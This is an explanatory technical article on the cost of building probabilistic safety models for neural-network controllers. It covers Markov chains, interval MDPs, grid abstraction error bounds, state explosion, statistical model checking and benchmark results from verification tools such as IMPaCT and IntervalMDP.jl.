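# The cost of building probabilistic models for the safety analysis of high-dimensional learned controllers

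## What is a probabilistic safety model, and what does it mean to work without one?

A probabilistic safety model lists the situations that a machine and its surroundings can be in, and gives the probability of passing from each situation to the next. An analyst can use it to calculate how likely the machine is to cause an accident within a given time. Engineers use these models for distributed protocols, energy networks and air traffic. Machines controlled by a neural network are harder to model because the list soon becomes too long to write down. Researchers have developed a second family of methods that draw conclusions about safety without such a list.

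Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's acceleration to hold a set speed and keep a safe distance from the car in front. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version used as one of 12 problems in a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and returns an acceleration command. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds, which makes 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The yes-or-no question in the competition is whether the gap can fall below the safe distance in the 5 seconds after the lead car, 79 to 100 metres ahead, suddenly brakes. A probabilistic question about the same car is how likely it is to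 get too close within 50 seconds on a road where the driver ahead brakes at random moments.

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that describe it completely at one moment, and the *state dimension*, n, is how many numbers there are. Here n is six, for the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The *action* is the acceleration command. The *controller* is the rule that picks an action from the state, or from whatever part of the state the sensors provide (the network above receives the gap and the speeds, but neither car's acceleration). In reinforcement learning, where a program learns such a rule by trial and error, the rule is usually called a *policy*. The controller, cars and road together form the *closed-loop system*. Safety is a property of that whole system, because a command to speed up gently is harmless with 100 metres of clear road but a mistake with 53. The *horizon*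 is the length of time considered, here 50 seconds, or 500 control steps. A *run* is one sequence of states from the start to the horizon, and the *failure probability* is the chance that a run enters an unsafe state.

### From transition probabilities to a failure probability

A *transition probability* is the chance of moving from one state to another in one step under a given action. If the controller is fixed and these probabilities depend only on the present state, a system with finitely many states is a *Markov chain*. The state includes the accelerations to meet this condition. Two cars 60 metres apart at equal speeds may be about to move apart or closer together, depending on their accelerations, so without them the present state would not determine a single probability for each next state.

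A probabilistic model needs a source of randomness, and that source varies between papers. The competition problem has none, since the lead car brakes in a prescribed way. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) combines a neural controller, a deterministic description of the physical environment and a fault model, which gives the probability that a command goes wrong. A command might fail to execute with probability p, leaving the state unchanged, or it might "stick" and execute twice. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022), which covers cruise control and other tasks, places the randomness in the controller, which chooses its action at random.

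Both papers compute the failure probability by the same recursion. Write F(s, k) for the chance of failure within k steps from state s, and P(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′. Then:

- F(s, k) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- F(s, 0) = 0 if s is safe;
- otherwise F(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) · F(s′, k−1), with the sum running over all possible next states s′.

The risk over k steps is the average of the risks over the remaining k−1 steps from each possible next state, weighted by the probability of reaching that state.

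A chain with three states can illustrate the mechanism. The car is Safe, Near or Failed. From Safe, it moves to Near with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays Safe. From Near, it moves to Failed with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to Safe. The calculation starts from a horizon of zero and works upwards.

| Steps left | Failure probability from Safe | Failure probability from Near |
|---|---|---|
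| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.216 |

From Safe, the chance of failure is 0.02 within two steps, 0.038 within three, about 0.60 within 50, and more than 0.999 within 500. A failure probability therefore means little without a stated horizon. *EigenSafe* (2025), a paper on learned safety estimates, points out that over an infinite horizon, the probability of staying safe is typically zero from every state unless the system can be made safe with certainty, so this probability cannot be used to rank states by safety.

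The recursion takes little computation once the table of transition probabilities exists, since each step uses each entry once. Building the table takes much more. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so the analyst first has to divide the range of states into *cells* and treat each cell as one state of a finite model, called an *abstraction*. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021) note in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* that the work of constructing one grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In Bacci and Parker's 2022 experiments, building the model took most of the running time and solving it took little.

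### When the model leaves something open

An analyst may have no grounds for assigning a probability to some events that affect safety, such as whether the driver ahead brakes or holds speed. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) handles this by giving each state one or more actions, each with its own transition probabilities, without specifying which action occurs. If the actions are the controller's, fixing the controller determines which one occurs in each state, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. If they are someone else's, the analyst can compute the worst case. Suppose that in Near the lead driver may either hold speed, with the same 0.2 chance of failure as before, or brake, with a chance of 0.5. Taking the larger value at every step raises the probability of failure within three steps of starting in Safe to 0.095. This is an upper bound for any driver, including one who brakes only at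 the worst moments.

An *interval MDP* gives each probability a lower and an upper bound instead of an exact value. If the analyst knows only that the chance of moving from Near to Failed is between 0.1 and 0.3, the three-step failure probability from Safe lies between 0.019 and 0.057. The resulting intervals can be much wider than the input intervals. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) analyse a cooperative children's board game in which the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. They then let the probability of each face of the die vary by 1/36 around 1/6. The best achievable chance of winning becomes 0.80 with the most favourable probabilities and 0.43 with the least favourable, a larger effect than the players' choices have.

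Dividing the state space into cells introduces both kinds of openness even when the real system has neither. One cell contains many exact states, and the controller may brake in some and accelerate in others. In their 2020 paper, Bacci and Parker split each cell into parts on which the controller acts uniformly, and treat the choice among the parts as nondeterministic in the MDP. If the controller chooses actions at random, its probabilities can vary across a cell, so their 2022 method bounds them with intervals. In both cases they prove that the highest failure probability in the abstraction is at least as large as the true one. An analysis with this property is *sound*, meaning that its bound holds for the system as described despite the detail lost by grouping states into cells.

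A sound bound can still be loose. The cruise controller in the 2022 paper follows a lead car that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and it can either speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second squared. Its own car starts 3 to 10 metres behind at 26 to 32 metres per second, and failure means running into the lead car. Over seven steps, Bacci and Parker obtained upper bounds on the failure probability between 0.031 and 0.62, depending on the shape and fineness of the cells and on whether they merged overlapping ones. All of these bounds are correct and the lowest is the most informative, but they cover only seven steps, far fewer than 500.

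### What a model checker does with the model

*Probabilistic model checkers*, such as PRISM and Storm, are programs that carry out this recursion on models of realistic size. They take a Markov chain or MDP and a precisely stated property, and compute the probability that the property holds. Instead of entering a table of transitions, the user usually writes a short description of the variables, the possible actions and their effects, in PRISM's modelling language or in Python. The program generates every reachable state from this description. For the board game that Volk and colleagues describe, a few pages of code yield about 22,500 states. The program then simplifies the model where it can and solves the resulting equations, by default to a precision of about one in a million.

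A neural controller fits into this procedure with little change, as long as the environment has finitely many states. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses a tool called COOL-MC, which begins at the start state, runs the network to find its action there, adds the states to which that action can lead, and repeats until it finds no new states. The result is the controller's Markov chain, and Storm computes the controller's failure probability from the whole chain, without sampling. In Gross's experiments, a language model writes the weights of small networks directly. After a round of corrections, one network's agreement with the optimal action rose to 98.4% of the states in a test set, but the network became less safe and violated a requirement about fuel reserves, which only the computed probability revealed.

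One calculation on an explicit model, even a large one, gives the failure probability from every start state, as the table for the three-state chain did for Near and Safe. The analyst can then look up the worst start state or map the region from which the risk stays below a chosen limit. With an MDP, the program also returns the choices that produce the worst or best case. The best case shows how much a controller could be improved. If no controller could push the failure probability below 0.03, one that reaches 0.031 is nearly as good as possible.

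The model also describes how the system can fail. In the small chain, only two paths from Safe reach Failed within three steps. Safe → Near → Failed has probability 0.02, and Safe → Safe → Near → Failed has probability 0.018, which together give the 0.038. Both pass through Near, so someone who wants to reduce the risk can calculate how much halving the chance of entering Near would help.

### Two meanings of "model-free"

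All of this is *model-based* analysis, in which someone writes down transition probabilities or equations of motion and reasons from them. *Model-free* analysis uses only runs of the system. However, "model-free" covers two different situations, and authors do not always say which they mean.

In one case, the analyst has a simulator. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a lane-keeping assistant, an F-16 flight controller and an artificial pancreas, among others. It assumes no formula for the system's behaviour, only a program that accepts a set of parameters and returns a run. The program contains equations, often very detailed ones, but the analysis uses only the runs, which the simulator can produce in any number and from any start state. The user supplies the probability distribution of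 the parameters.

In the other situation, the analyst has only recorded runs, such as logs from test drives, and can neither choose the start states nor request more runs. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* and divide its methods into "indirect" and "direct". Indirect methods fit a model to the data and then analyse the model, so they are still model-based and add the error of the fit. Direct methods derive the guarantee from the recordings without fitting a model. Their main difficulty is justifying claims about unrecorded runs.

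Individual papers use "model-free" more loosely. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) defines the probability of a run as the probability of its start state times the transition probabilities along it, and calls the problem model-free because that distribution is unavailable. This definition leaves open whether a simulator may be available. *EigenSafe* applies the term to methods based on reinforcement learning, and recommends them for complex or high-dimensional systems whose dynamics are unknown. In reinforcement learning, "model-free" usually describes how a controller learned, which doesn't determine how it is verified later. Bacci and Parker, for example, used an explicit model to verify a cruise controller trained with a model-free method.

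### Counting failures instead

Without transition probabilities, the plainest way to estimate a failure probability is to watch N independent runs and divide the number of failures by N. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how wrong the result can be. Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The chance that the average score misses the true failure probability by e or more is then at most 2·exp(−2Ne²). To keep that chance below some small number d, the analyst solves for N:

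N ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, e and d are both 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.005 gives 737.8, so 738 runs are enough.

This formula does not include the state dimension n. The three-state chain and a walking robot with dozens of joints both need 738 runs, although each of the robot's runs will take longer to simulate. For the cruise controller, with its horizon of 50 seconds, 738 runs require 369,000 evaluations of a small network. *Statistical model checking*, the practice of estimating or testing failure probabilities from simulated runs, is attractive mainly because the number of runs does not depend on n.

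The 738 runs provide less information than a model would. They support one number, for one controller and one distribution of start states, and that average can be low even if the car nearly always fails from a small group of start states. The tolerance is also large compared with the risks being estimated. For the small chain, where the true three-step value is 0.038, estimates of 0.01 and 0.08 would both meet the guarantee. Recorded runs can replace simulated ones in the formula only if they are independent of each other and come from the same controller under the same conditions as the runs the analyst cares about. A log does not qualify if one driver repeats the same commute or if engineers retrained the network halfway through.

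## Why does the model grow so fast as state variables are added?

The formula for the number of runs does not include the state dimension n, but the size of an explicit model grows exponentially with n. Suppose an analyst divides the range of each variable into c intervals. One variable gives c cells, two give c × c, and n variables give cⁿ. The table of transition probabilities has a row for every cell the system may be in and a column for every cell it may enter next, so it has cⁿ × cⁿ = c²ⁿ entries for a single action. With ten intervals per variable, each extra variable multiplies the number of cells by 10 and the number of entries by 100.

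### Filling in the table

Wooding and Lavaei (2024), in *IMPaCT*, present a software tool that builds interval MDPs from equations of motion. The user supplies the equations, the distribution of the random noise, the range of each variable and the width of the cells. In its simplest form, for a single processor, the program works as follows:

1. It divides the states, the actions and the disturbances into cells. A disturbance is an outside influence with a known range but no known probabilities, such as the braking of the driver ahead.
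2. It picks a representative point in each cell.
3. It labels each state cell as safe, as part of a target, or as one to avoid.
4. For every combination of disturbance, action and safe starting cell, it goes through all the safe destination cells and computes the lowest and the highest probability of landing there in one step.
5. For the same combination, it adds up the probabilities of entering the target and of entering the region to avoid, which includes leaving the grid.

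Step 4 needs two numbers because a starting cell contains many exact states. For example, suppose a system has one variable that changes only by Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each cell is 1 wide. The chance of landing between 1 and 2 is 0.136 from 0, the left edge of the first cell, and 0.341 from 1, its right edge. The entry for this pair of cells is therefore the interval from 0.136 to 0.341.

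In this example the extremes lie at the edges of the cell, but in general the program has to search for them. IMPaCT uses a numerical optimiser that tries points and moves towards better ones. Its default is a local search, which can stop at a point that is not the true extreme, so the bounds may be wrong. For systems with linear equations and Gaussian noise, *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) reduces the search to convex optimisation problems, where a local optimum is also the global one.

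Wooding and Lavaei give the cost of the whole procedure as O(2κd), meaning that the running time grows in proportion to 2κd. The 2 stands for the lower and upper bounds, κ is the work of one search, and d is the number of entries in one table:

d = (cⁿ × aᵐ × wᵖ) × cⁿ

Here a is the number of intervals for each of m action variables, and w is the number for each of p disturbance variables. The bracket counts the rows and the last factor counts the columns. Five levels of acceleration as actions and five levels of braking by the car ahead as disturbances would make the table 25 times larger. If the controller is fixed, the program no longer has to loop over actions, but it must work out what the controller does across each cell, which takes extra computation for a neural network.

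The searches are independent, so the tool can divide them among processors, and the running time falls in proportion to the number of processors. With ten intervals per variable, adding one variable without increasing the running time takes a hundred times as many processors.

The table below assumes ten intervals per variable, one action, no disturbance, and 8 bytes per entry, the usual size of a decimal number in a computer.

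| State variables | Cells | Entries in one table | Memory for both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10⁴ | 160 kilobytes |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10⁸ | 1.6 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1 million | 10¹² | 16 terabytes |
| 12 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 16 trillion terabytes |

The cruise-control problem has six state variables. A drone that moves as a single rigid body has 12, for its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation.

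### Why coarser cells are no way out

Using fewer intervals shrinks the tables quickly. With two per variable, 12 variables make only 4,096 cells and both tables fit into 270 megabytes, but the entries become nearly useless.

Suppose that the gap between two cars shrinks by exactly 0.1 metres per control step and that the cells are 10 metres wide. The gap crosses into the next cell in one step only if it is within 0.1 metres of the lower edge of its current cell. The probability of crossing therefore lies between 0 and 1, and a worst-case calculation uses 1 at every step. In that calculation, a gap of 100 metres can vanish in 10 steps, or one second, when it would really take 1,000 steps. The resulting bound on the failure probability is sound but too loose to be useful.

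To avoid this, the cells have to be about as narrow as the distance the system covers in one step, or as the spread of the noise if that is larger. In this example, the gap alone needs about 1,000 intervals. Even 100 intervals for each of six variables give 10²⁴ entries, as many as 12 variables with ten intervals each.

Some tools store a single probability per entry, calculated from the representative point of the starting cell, instead of an interval. This halves the table and removes the search, but the finite model is then only an approximation, and the analyst needs a separate bound on its error. Abate, Katoen and colleagues (2010) prove such a bound in *Approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), in *FAUST²*, a description of a tool that builds these models, give it in its plainest form:

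error ≤ N · h · δ · V

N is the number of steps, δ is the largest distance between two points in the same cell, and V is the volume of the part of the state space under study. The *Lipschitz constant* h is the fastest rate at which the probability density of landing at any given point changes as the starting point moves.

The proof works backwards from the horizon, where the real system and the finite model agree. One step earlier, the model replaces the true state with the representative point of its cell, which is at most δ away. This changes the probability density at each possible next state by at most hδ, and so changes the probability of staying safe by at most hδV. The error from later steps carries over, but averaging over the next states cannot enlarge it. Each step therefore adds at most hδV to the error, so the total over N steps is at most NhδV.

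The formula requires very fine grids. Take one variable with a range of 10 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 1. Then h is 1/(σ²√(2πe)), or about 0.242, a constant that also appears in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015). Over 50 steps, the error is at most 50 × 0.242 × 10 × δ, or 121δ. Reducing this bound to 0.05 requires cells about 0.0004 wide, or 24,000 cells. With two such variables, the volume rises from 10 to 100, and the same calculation gives about 137,000 intervals per variable, or 19 billion cells. For a fixed accuracy, c therefore rises with n, so the table grows faster than exponentially.

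Halving the width of the cells halves the error bound, but it multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ and the number of entries by 4ⁿ. For six variables these factors are 64 and 4,096. Lowering the bound from 0.8 to 0.05 takes four halvings, which makes the table 280 trillion times as large.

Less noise makes the bound larger. In the one-variable example, halving the standard deviation multiplies h by four, and Lavaei and colleagues point out that the bound goes to infinity as the noise vanishes. This matters for vehicles and robots. A car's position, for example, usually changes by its speed times the length of the step, with no noise of its own. The density then has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the formula does not apply. Lavaei and colleagues list later work that derives error bounds for some systems with such abrupt transition probabilities.

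### Errors over a long horizon

Because of the factor N, the error bound for a single-valued grid grows in proportion to the horizon. A bound above 1 is uninformative, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Wooding and Lavaei wanted guarantees over an unlimited time, so they chose intervals instead.

Interval results always lie between 0 and 1, but they can cover most of that range. The three-state chain from the previous section, where the probability of moving from Near to Failed is between 0.1 and 0.3, illustrates this.

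| Steps | Lowest failure probability from Safe | Highest failure probability from Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The gap between the bounds is 0.04 after three steps and 0.39 after 50. It then closes, because failure becomes nearly certain whatever the exact probability. For systems that seldom fail, which are the kind safety analysts hope to have, the gap keeps widening for a long time.

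The width also depends on which probabilities the worst case can use. If every probability in a row is set to its upper bound, the total can be well above 1. Cauchi and colleagues allow only probabilities that lie within their intervals and sum to 1, so raising the chance of one outcome means lowering the chance of others. They credit this restriction with keeping the error from exploding, and report errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier grid methods. Long horizons therefore harm interval models less than the factor N implies, if the intervals start out narrow.

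### The same explosion in discrete variables

Variables that take only a few values, such as a switch or a fault flag, need no rounding, but they multiply the number of states in the same way. Forty on-off switches have about 10¹² combinations. Computer scientists who analyze software and protocols call this problem *state explosion*.

Many machines have both kinds of variable. Abate and colleagues test their method on a building in which each room has a temperature and a heater that is on or off. With r rooms and l temperature intervals per room, the finite model has 2ʳ × lʳ + 1 states. The extra state represents every situation in which some room is too hot or too cold. With five intervals, each added room multiplies the number of states by 10. On a desktop computer with 1 gigabyte of memory, the analysis took 0.08 seconds for one room, 12.6 seconds for three, 32 minutes for four and 10.8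 hours for five.

None of these runs came close to a guaranteed result. For two rooms, Abate and colleagues plot the probability that both temperatures stay in range for 50 steps, using ten intervals per room. With their parameters, their formula gives an error bound of about 36,000 for that grid. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take some 7 million intervals per room. They describe the bound as conservative, and the plotted values may be quite accurate, but the theorem does not establish that they are.

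In a purely discrete model, the rules of a protocol or game often make most combinations of variable values unreachable, and a model checker generates only the reachable states. A grid model of a system with Gaussian noise lacks this advantage, because the noise can move the system into any cell with some tiny probability.

### Building, storing and solving

The analyst pays for the model three times, and the three costs respond to different remedies.

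Building the model usually takes the most time. In the two-room example, extending the horizon from 10 steps to 5,000 raised the total time only from 1.53 to 1.66 seconds, so nearly all of that time went into constructing the table. Meng and Liu (2023), in *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems*, likewise say that the complexity of the abstraction is usually what determines how efficient such methods are.

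The time needed to compute each entry depends heavily on the form of the noise. If each variable has its own independent Gaussian noise, the probability of landing in a box-shaped cell is a product of n one-dimensional probabilities, which a computer evaluates almost instantly. A gust of wind that pushes a drone sideways and tilts it at the same time makes the noise correlated, and the product no longer applies. IMPaCT then estimates each probability by Monte Carlo integration, which averages the density over many random points. If the search for each bound tries 50 starting states and each integral uses 10,000 points, computing the 200 million bounds of the four-variable model takes 10¹⁴ evaluations of the density. The random points also introduce sampling error, which the intervals would have to include to remain sound.

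Storage benefits most from *sparsity*, the presence of many zeros in the table. In one step a system usually reaches only nearby cells, so a program can store only the non-zero entries. If each variable can only stay in its interval or move to an adjacent one, each row has at most 3ⁿ non-zero entries instead of 10ⁿ. For six variables, this shrinks the two tables from 16 terabytes to about 12 gigabytes, plus some space to record where the entries belong. For 12 variables, they still take 8.5 million terabytes. Each extra variable multiplies the storage by 30 instead of 100, so the growth is still exponential.

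Gaussian noise makes every transition probability positive, so the modeler has to decide which ones are small enough to ignore. Abate and colleagues set every entry below 0.00001 to zero and rescaled the others. Between 7% and 13% of the 160,801 entries in the two-room table remained, depending on how the heaters switch. Their error bound does not cover this change to the table. In the worst case, 401 dropped entries per row could add up to 0.004 per time step, or 0.2 over 50 steps, though the real effect is probably far smaller. Heaters that switch more abruptly gave a table with fewer nonzero entries, but they also raise the Lipschitz constant, so the same accuracy requires a finer grid.

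Zero entries reduce build time less than they reduce memory use. IMPaCT can compute all the upper bounds first and skip the lower bound wherever the upper one is zero. If 90% of the entries are zero, the number of searches falls only from 2d to 1.1d, because the program must still examine every pair of cells once to find the zeros.

The solver repeats the recursion for each step of the horizon. With intervals, it must also solve a small optimisation for each row at each step to find the worst probabilities the intervals allow. For an unlimited horizon, IMPaCT runs the calculation twice, once starting from 0 for every cell and once from 1, and stops when the two results nearly meet. This doubles the work, but the gap between the results shows how far the calculation is from the answer, which a single run would not show.

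### What is worst-case, and which systems escape

The count c²ⁿ is exact for a uniform grid with a full table. It is not a lower limit on the difficulty of the safety question itself, which other methods may answer without a grid. The problem persists for methods that divide up the state space. In their 2026 survey, Samari and colleagues still describe it as typical for computational demands to grow exponentially with the state and action dimensions.

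The error formula is also a worst case in that it applies the steepest change in density anywhere to the whole state space, and the size of the largest cell to every cell. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues replace the single constant h with a separate one for each pair of cells. Their tool can also start from a coarse grid and split only the cells that contribute most to the error, until the total error falls below a limit the user sets. This produces smaller models for the same guarantee, though finding them generally takes more computing time. It helps most when the density changes sharply in only a small part of the state space, and least when it changes sharply everywhere.

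Meng and Liu prove that refinement eventually works for a broad class of systems with random noise. For any precision the analyst chooses, some finite model has bounds that contain the true probability and are no wider than those of a very slightly disturbed version of the system. The theorem does not limit the size of that model.

Some systems need no grid over their states. A system is *incrementally stable* if runs that start in different states but receive the same inputs converge over time. Room temperatures usually behave like this, since two identical rooms with the same heating end up equally warm even if they started at different temperatures. The latest inputs then roughly determine the system's current state, so sequences of inputs can serve as the states of the finite model. Zamani, Tkachev and Abate (2016), in *Towards Scalable Synthesis of Stochastic Control Systems*, develop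 this idea and use it to schedule two traffic lights on a road model with five state variables, which they argue methods that divide the state space cannot handle. The size of their model depends on the number of inputs and on how long the starting state keeps affecting the system, so the model can still be huge if that effect fades slowly. Lavaei and colleagues add that error bounds based on incremental stability do not become extremely large when the noise is small.

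The two cars in the cruise-control problem do not qualify if the acceleration commands are the inputs. If two copies of the same car start at different speeds and receive identical commands, their difference in speed stays the same and they move further apart with every step.

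## How far have better tools and system structure pushed the limit?

Existing tools can build and solve grid models of some systems with seven state variables, but the bounds they return on several of the largest benchmarks are useless. The number of variables alone therefore overstates what the tools achieve.

The table below lists runs of two programs. Wooding and Lavaei ran IMPaCT, whose algorithm the previous section followed, on a computer with 128 processor cores and 2 terabytes of memory. IntervalMDP.jl stores transition probabilities more compactly. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives two of its results, from a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The report covers the stochastic category of the yearly competition that also includes the cruise-control problem. The last row comes from *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems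 via structural IMDP abstractions* (2025), for which Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti used 12 cores of a supercomputer.

| Tool | System | Variables | Cells | Actions | Memory | Time to build | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPaCT | Robot | 2 | 1,681 | 441 | 17.6 GB | 81 s | 17 min |
| IMPaCT | Vehicle | 3 | 15,435 | 99 | 185 GB | 39 min | 1.6 h |
| IMPaCT | Heated rooms | 5 | 7,776 | 36 | 35 GB | 2.8 min | 1.6 min |
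| IMPaCT | Building | 7 | 107,163 | none | 184 GB | 3.5 h | unfinished after 24 h |
| IMPaCT | Uncoupled test system | 14 | 16,384 | none | 4.3 GB | 28 min | 68 s |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Building | 7 | 4,915,200 | 8 | 0.8 GB | 6 s | 2.2 h |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 25 | 3.0 GB | 5.2 h | 26 h |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Linear test system | 7 | 2,097,152 | none | 2.3 GB | 66 s | 3.9 h |

The memory column covers the lower and upper bounds together, so its figures are twice those Wooding and Lavaei list for a single table. "None" means the system has no actions to choose from, as when the equations already include a fixed controller.

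Actions and disturbances can raise computing requirements as much as extra variables do. When Wooding and Lavaei gave the two-variable robot 11 levels of disturbance, its tables grew to 194 gigabytes, more than those of the seven-variable building, and solving took nearly six hours.

The 14-variable case is unusually easy for its dimension. Its grid has only two cells per variable, which gives 2¹⁴, or 16,384, cells in total. There are no actions, and the variables don't affect each other. Each variable's next value is 0.8 times its present value plus 0.2 times a random number. The noise is also independent across variables, so each entry of the table is quick to compute. IMPaCT still stored the full table. An older tool, StocHy, failed to finish the same case in 24 hours.

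Such a coarse grid gives almost no information about safety. Every variable must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. If the random numbers are standard normal and each cell covers half of that range, a system that starts at the centre stays safe for one step with probability 0.84, but the lower bound for its cell is 0.006 because the cell also contains a corner of the safe region. Wooding and Lavaei report times and memory for this case but no safety probability. They also note that over an unlimited horizon, the two safety bounds often end at 0 and 1, or both at 0.

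Both competition results for IntervalMDP.jl are weak because the guaranteed probability is zero or nearly zero. For the building, the guaranteed probability of keeping the temperature in range for six steps was below 10⁻¹⁰ from every cell, while the upper bound was close to 1. For the vehicle, the guaranteed probability of reaching the target was exactly zero, after 31 hours of computation. The vehicle's grid had only five to seven intervals per variable, so no cell lay entirely inside the target, and a sound lower bound cannot count a cell that lies partly outside.

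The competition's latest results for stochastic models are from 2025. The 2026 abstracts, in EasyChair's *ARCH26*, include no report on such models, and the competition had no stochastic category in 2024.

### One small table per variable

IntervalMDP.jl saves memory when the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others. It stores a separate table for each variable and multiplies their entries when it needs a transition probability. On a grid of four by five cells, this takes 4 + 5 = 9 entries per starting cell instead of 4 × 5 = 20.

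Mathiesen and colleagues call the resulting model an *orthogonally decoupled interval MDP*. Each entry has a lower and an upper bound, as in an ordinary interval MDP. With c intervals for each of n variables and A actions, the two kinds of model store this many numbers:

- ordinary interval MDP: 2 · A · cⁿ · cⁿ
- decoupled interval MDP: 2 · A · cⁿ · nc

There is still one row for every starting cell, but the number of columns falls from cⁿ to nc.

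The linear test system in the table has seven variables with eight intervals each, or 8⁷ = 2,097,152 cells, and no actions (A = 1). An ordinary model would store 2 × 2,097,152² numbers, about 8.8 trillion, which take 70.4 terabytes at 8 bytes each. The decoupled model stores 2 × 2,097,152 × 56, about 235 million, which take 1.9 gigabytes. Adding a ninth destination to each variable, for leaving the grid, raises the total to 2.1 gigabytes. Mathiesen and colleagues measured 2.3 gigabytes, so the formula accounts for nearly all of the measured memory. The 70.4 terabytes was calculated, because IMPaCT ran out of memory on this case.

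The separate tables also give tighter bounds. Suppose two variables move independently, the first down with probability at most 0.5 and the second down with probability at most 0.8. The chance that both move down is at most 0.4. If it is exactly 0.4, the two probabilities must be 0.5 and 0.8, so the other three outcomes have probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. An ordinary interval MDP keeps only a range for each of the four outcomes, so its worst case may combine 0.4 with 0.3, 0.08 and 0.22 for the other three, which independent variables cannot produce. Mathiesen and colleagues prove that their bounds are never looser than those from multiplying the intervals together. On a four-variable building model, the average guaranteed probability of staying safe rose from 0.09 to 0.26 on the same grid.

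The time needed to solve the model improves much less. At each step of the horizon, the program has to find the worst combination of probabilities for every starting cell. It works one variable at a time. It finds the worst case for the last variable under every combination of values of the others, then uses the results for the variable before it, and so on. The program therefore still visits every destination cell from every starting cell. The running time for each action is proportional to (cⁿ)² · log c, compared with (cⁿ)² · log cⁿ for an ordinary interval MDP, so both are quadratic in the number of cells, cⁿ.

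Solving the same test system took 360 seconds with six variables and 13,904 seconds with seven. The seventh variable multiplied the number of cells by 8 and the time by 39. The formula predicts that the time would grow by a factor of 64, and growth in proportion to the number of cells would have given 8. Two runs are too few to determine the exponent, but if each further variable also multiplies the time by 39, solving the problem for a drone with 12 state variables would take about 38,000 years on the same machine. Its tables would take up more than 100 terabytes.

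The linear system is also easy to certify. Each step multiplies every variable by 0.7 and subtracts a tenth of a neighbouring variable, so the system keeps returning to the middle of its safe range. Eight intervals per variable were enough to guarantee an average 0.95 probability of staying safe for ten steps. A similar number of intervals produced no guarantee for the seven-variable vehicle.

The method does not work with dependent noise, such as the gust of wind in the previous section, because the transition probabilities are then no longer products. There are two partial workarounds. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change of coordinates sometimes makes the noise independent, although a safe region that was a box in the old coordinates may no longer line up with the cells. Mathiesen and colleagues allow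 a weighted mixture of several noise distributions, each with independent components and its own set of tables. Such mixtures can come arbitrarily close to any distribution, but the analyst would have to bound the remaining error to keep the result sound.

Nazeri and colleagues build similar models from recorded transitions instead of equations. On systems with up to four variables, their models needed up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary interval MDP built from data. They caution that a compact transition table does not by itself make calculations on it tractable.

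### More processors and better algorithms

Dividing the work among processors reduces the time only by a constant factor. With ten intervals per variable, the 128 cores that Wooding and Lavaei used offset the added work of roughly one extra variable.

Graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of simple operations at once, have given mixed results. Wooding and Lavaei compared one with an ordinary desktop processor on six solving tasks. The GPU was faster only on the robot with 441 actions, taking 216 seconds instead of 577. On the five heated rooms, it took 76 seconds instead of 22. One likely reason is that their program still sorts the destination cells serially, one row at a time.

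A better algorithm saved more time than the GPU did. To find the worst-case probabilities that the intervals allow, it sorts the destinations from most to least dangerous and gives each one its lower bound. It then goes down the list, raising each destination's probability towards its upper bound until the total reaches 1. For a three-variable vehicle, this method took 241 seconds, while a general-purpose optimisation library took more than three hours on the same processor.

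AMYTISS, another tool in the competition, can avoid storing the table by computing each entry when it needs it and then discarding it. This saves most of the memory, but the program has to repeat the computation at every time step, which means 500 times for the cruise controller's 50 seconds.

### Finer cells only where they matter

*Adaptive refinement*, which splits only the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty, helps when those cells are few. Halving every cell of a six-variable grid along all six variables makes the table 4,096 times as large. On a grid of one million cells, splitting only the worst 5% in the same way gives 4.15 million cells and a table about 17 times as large.

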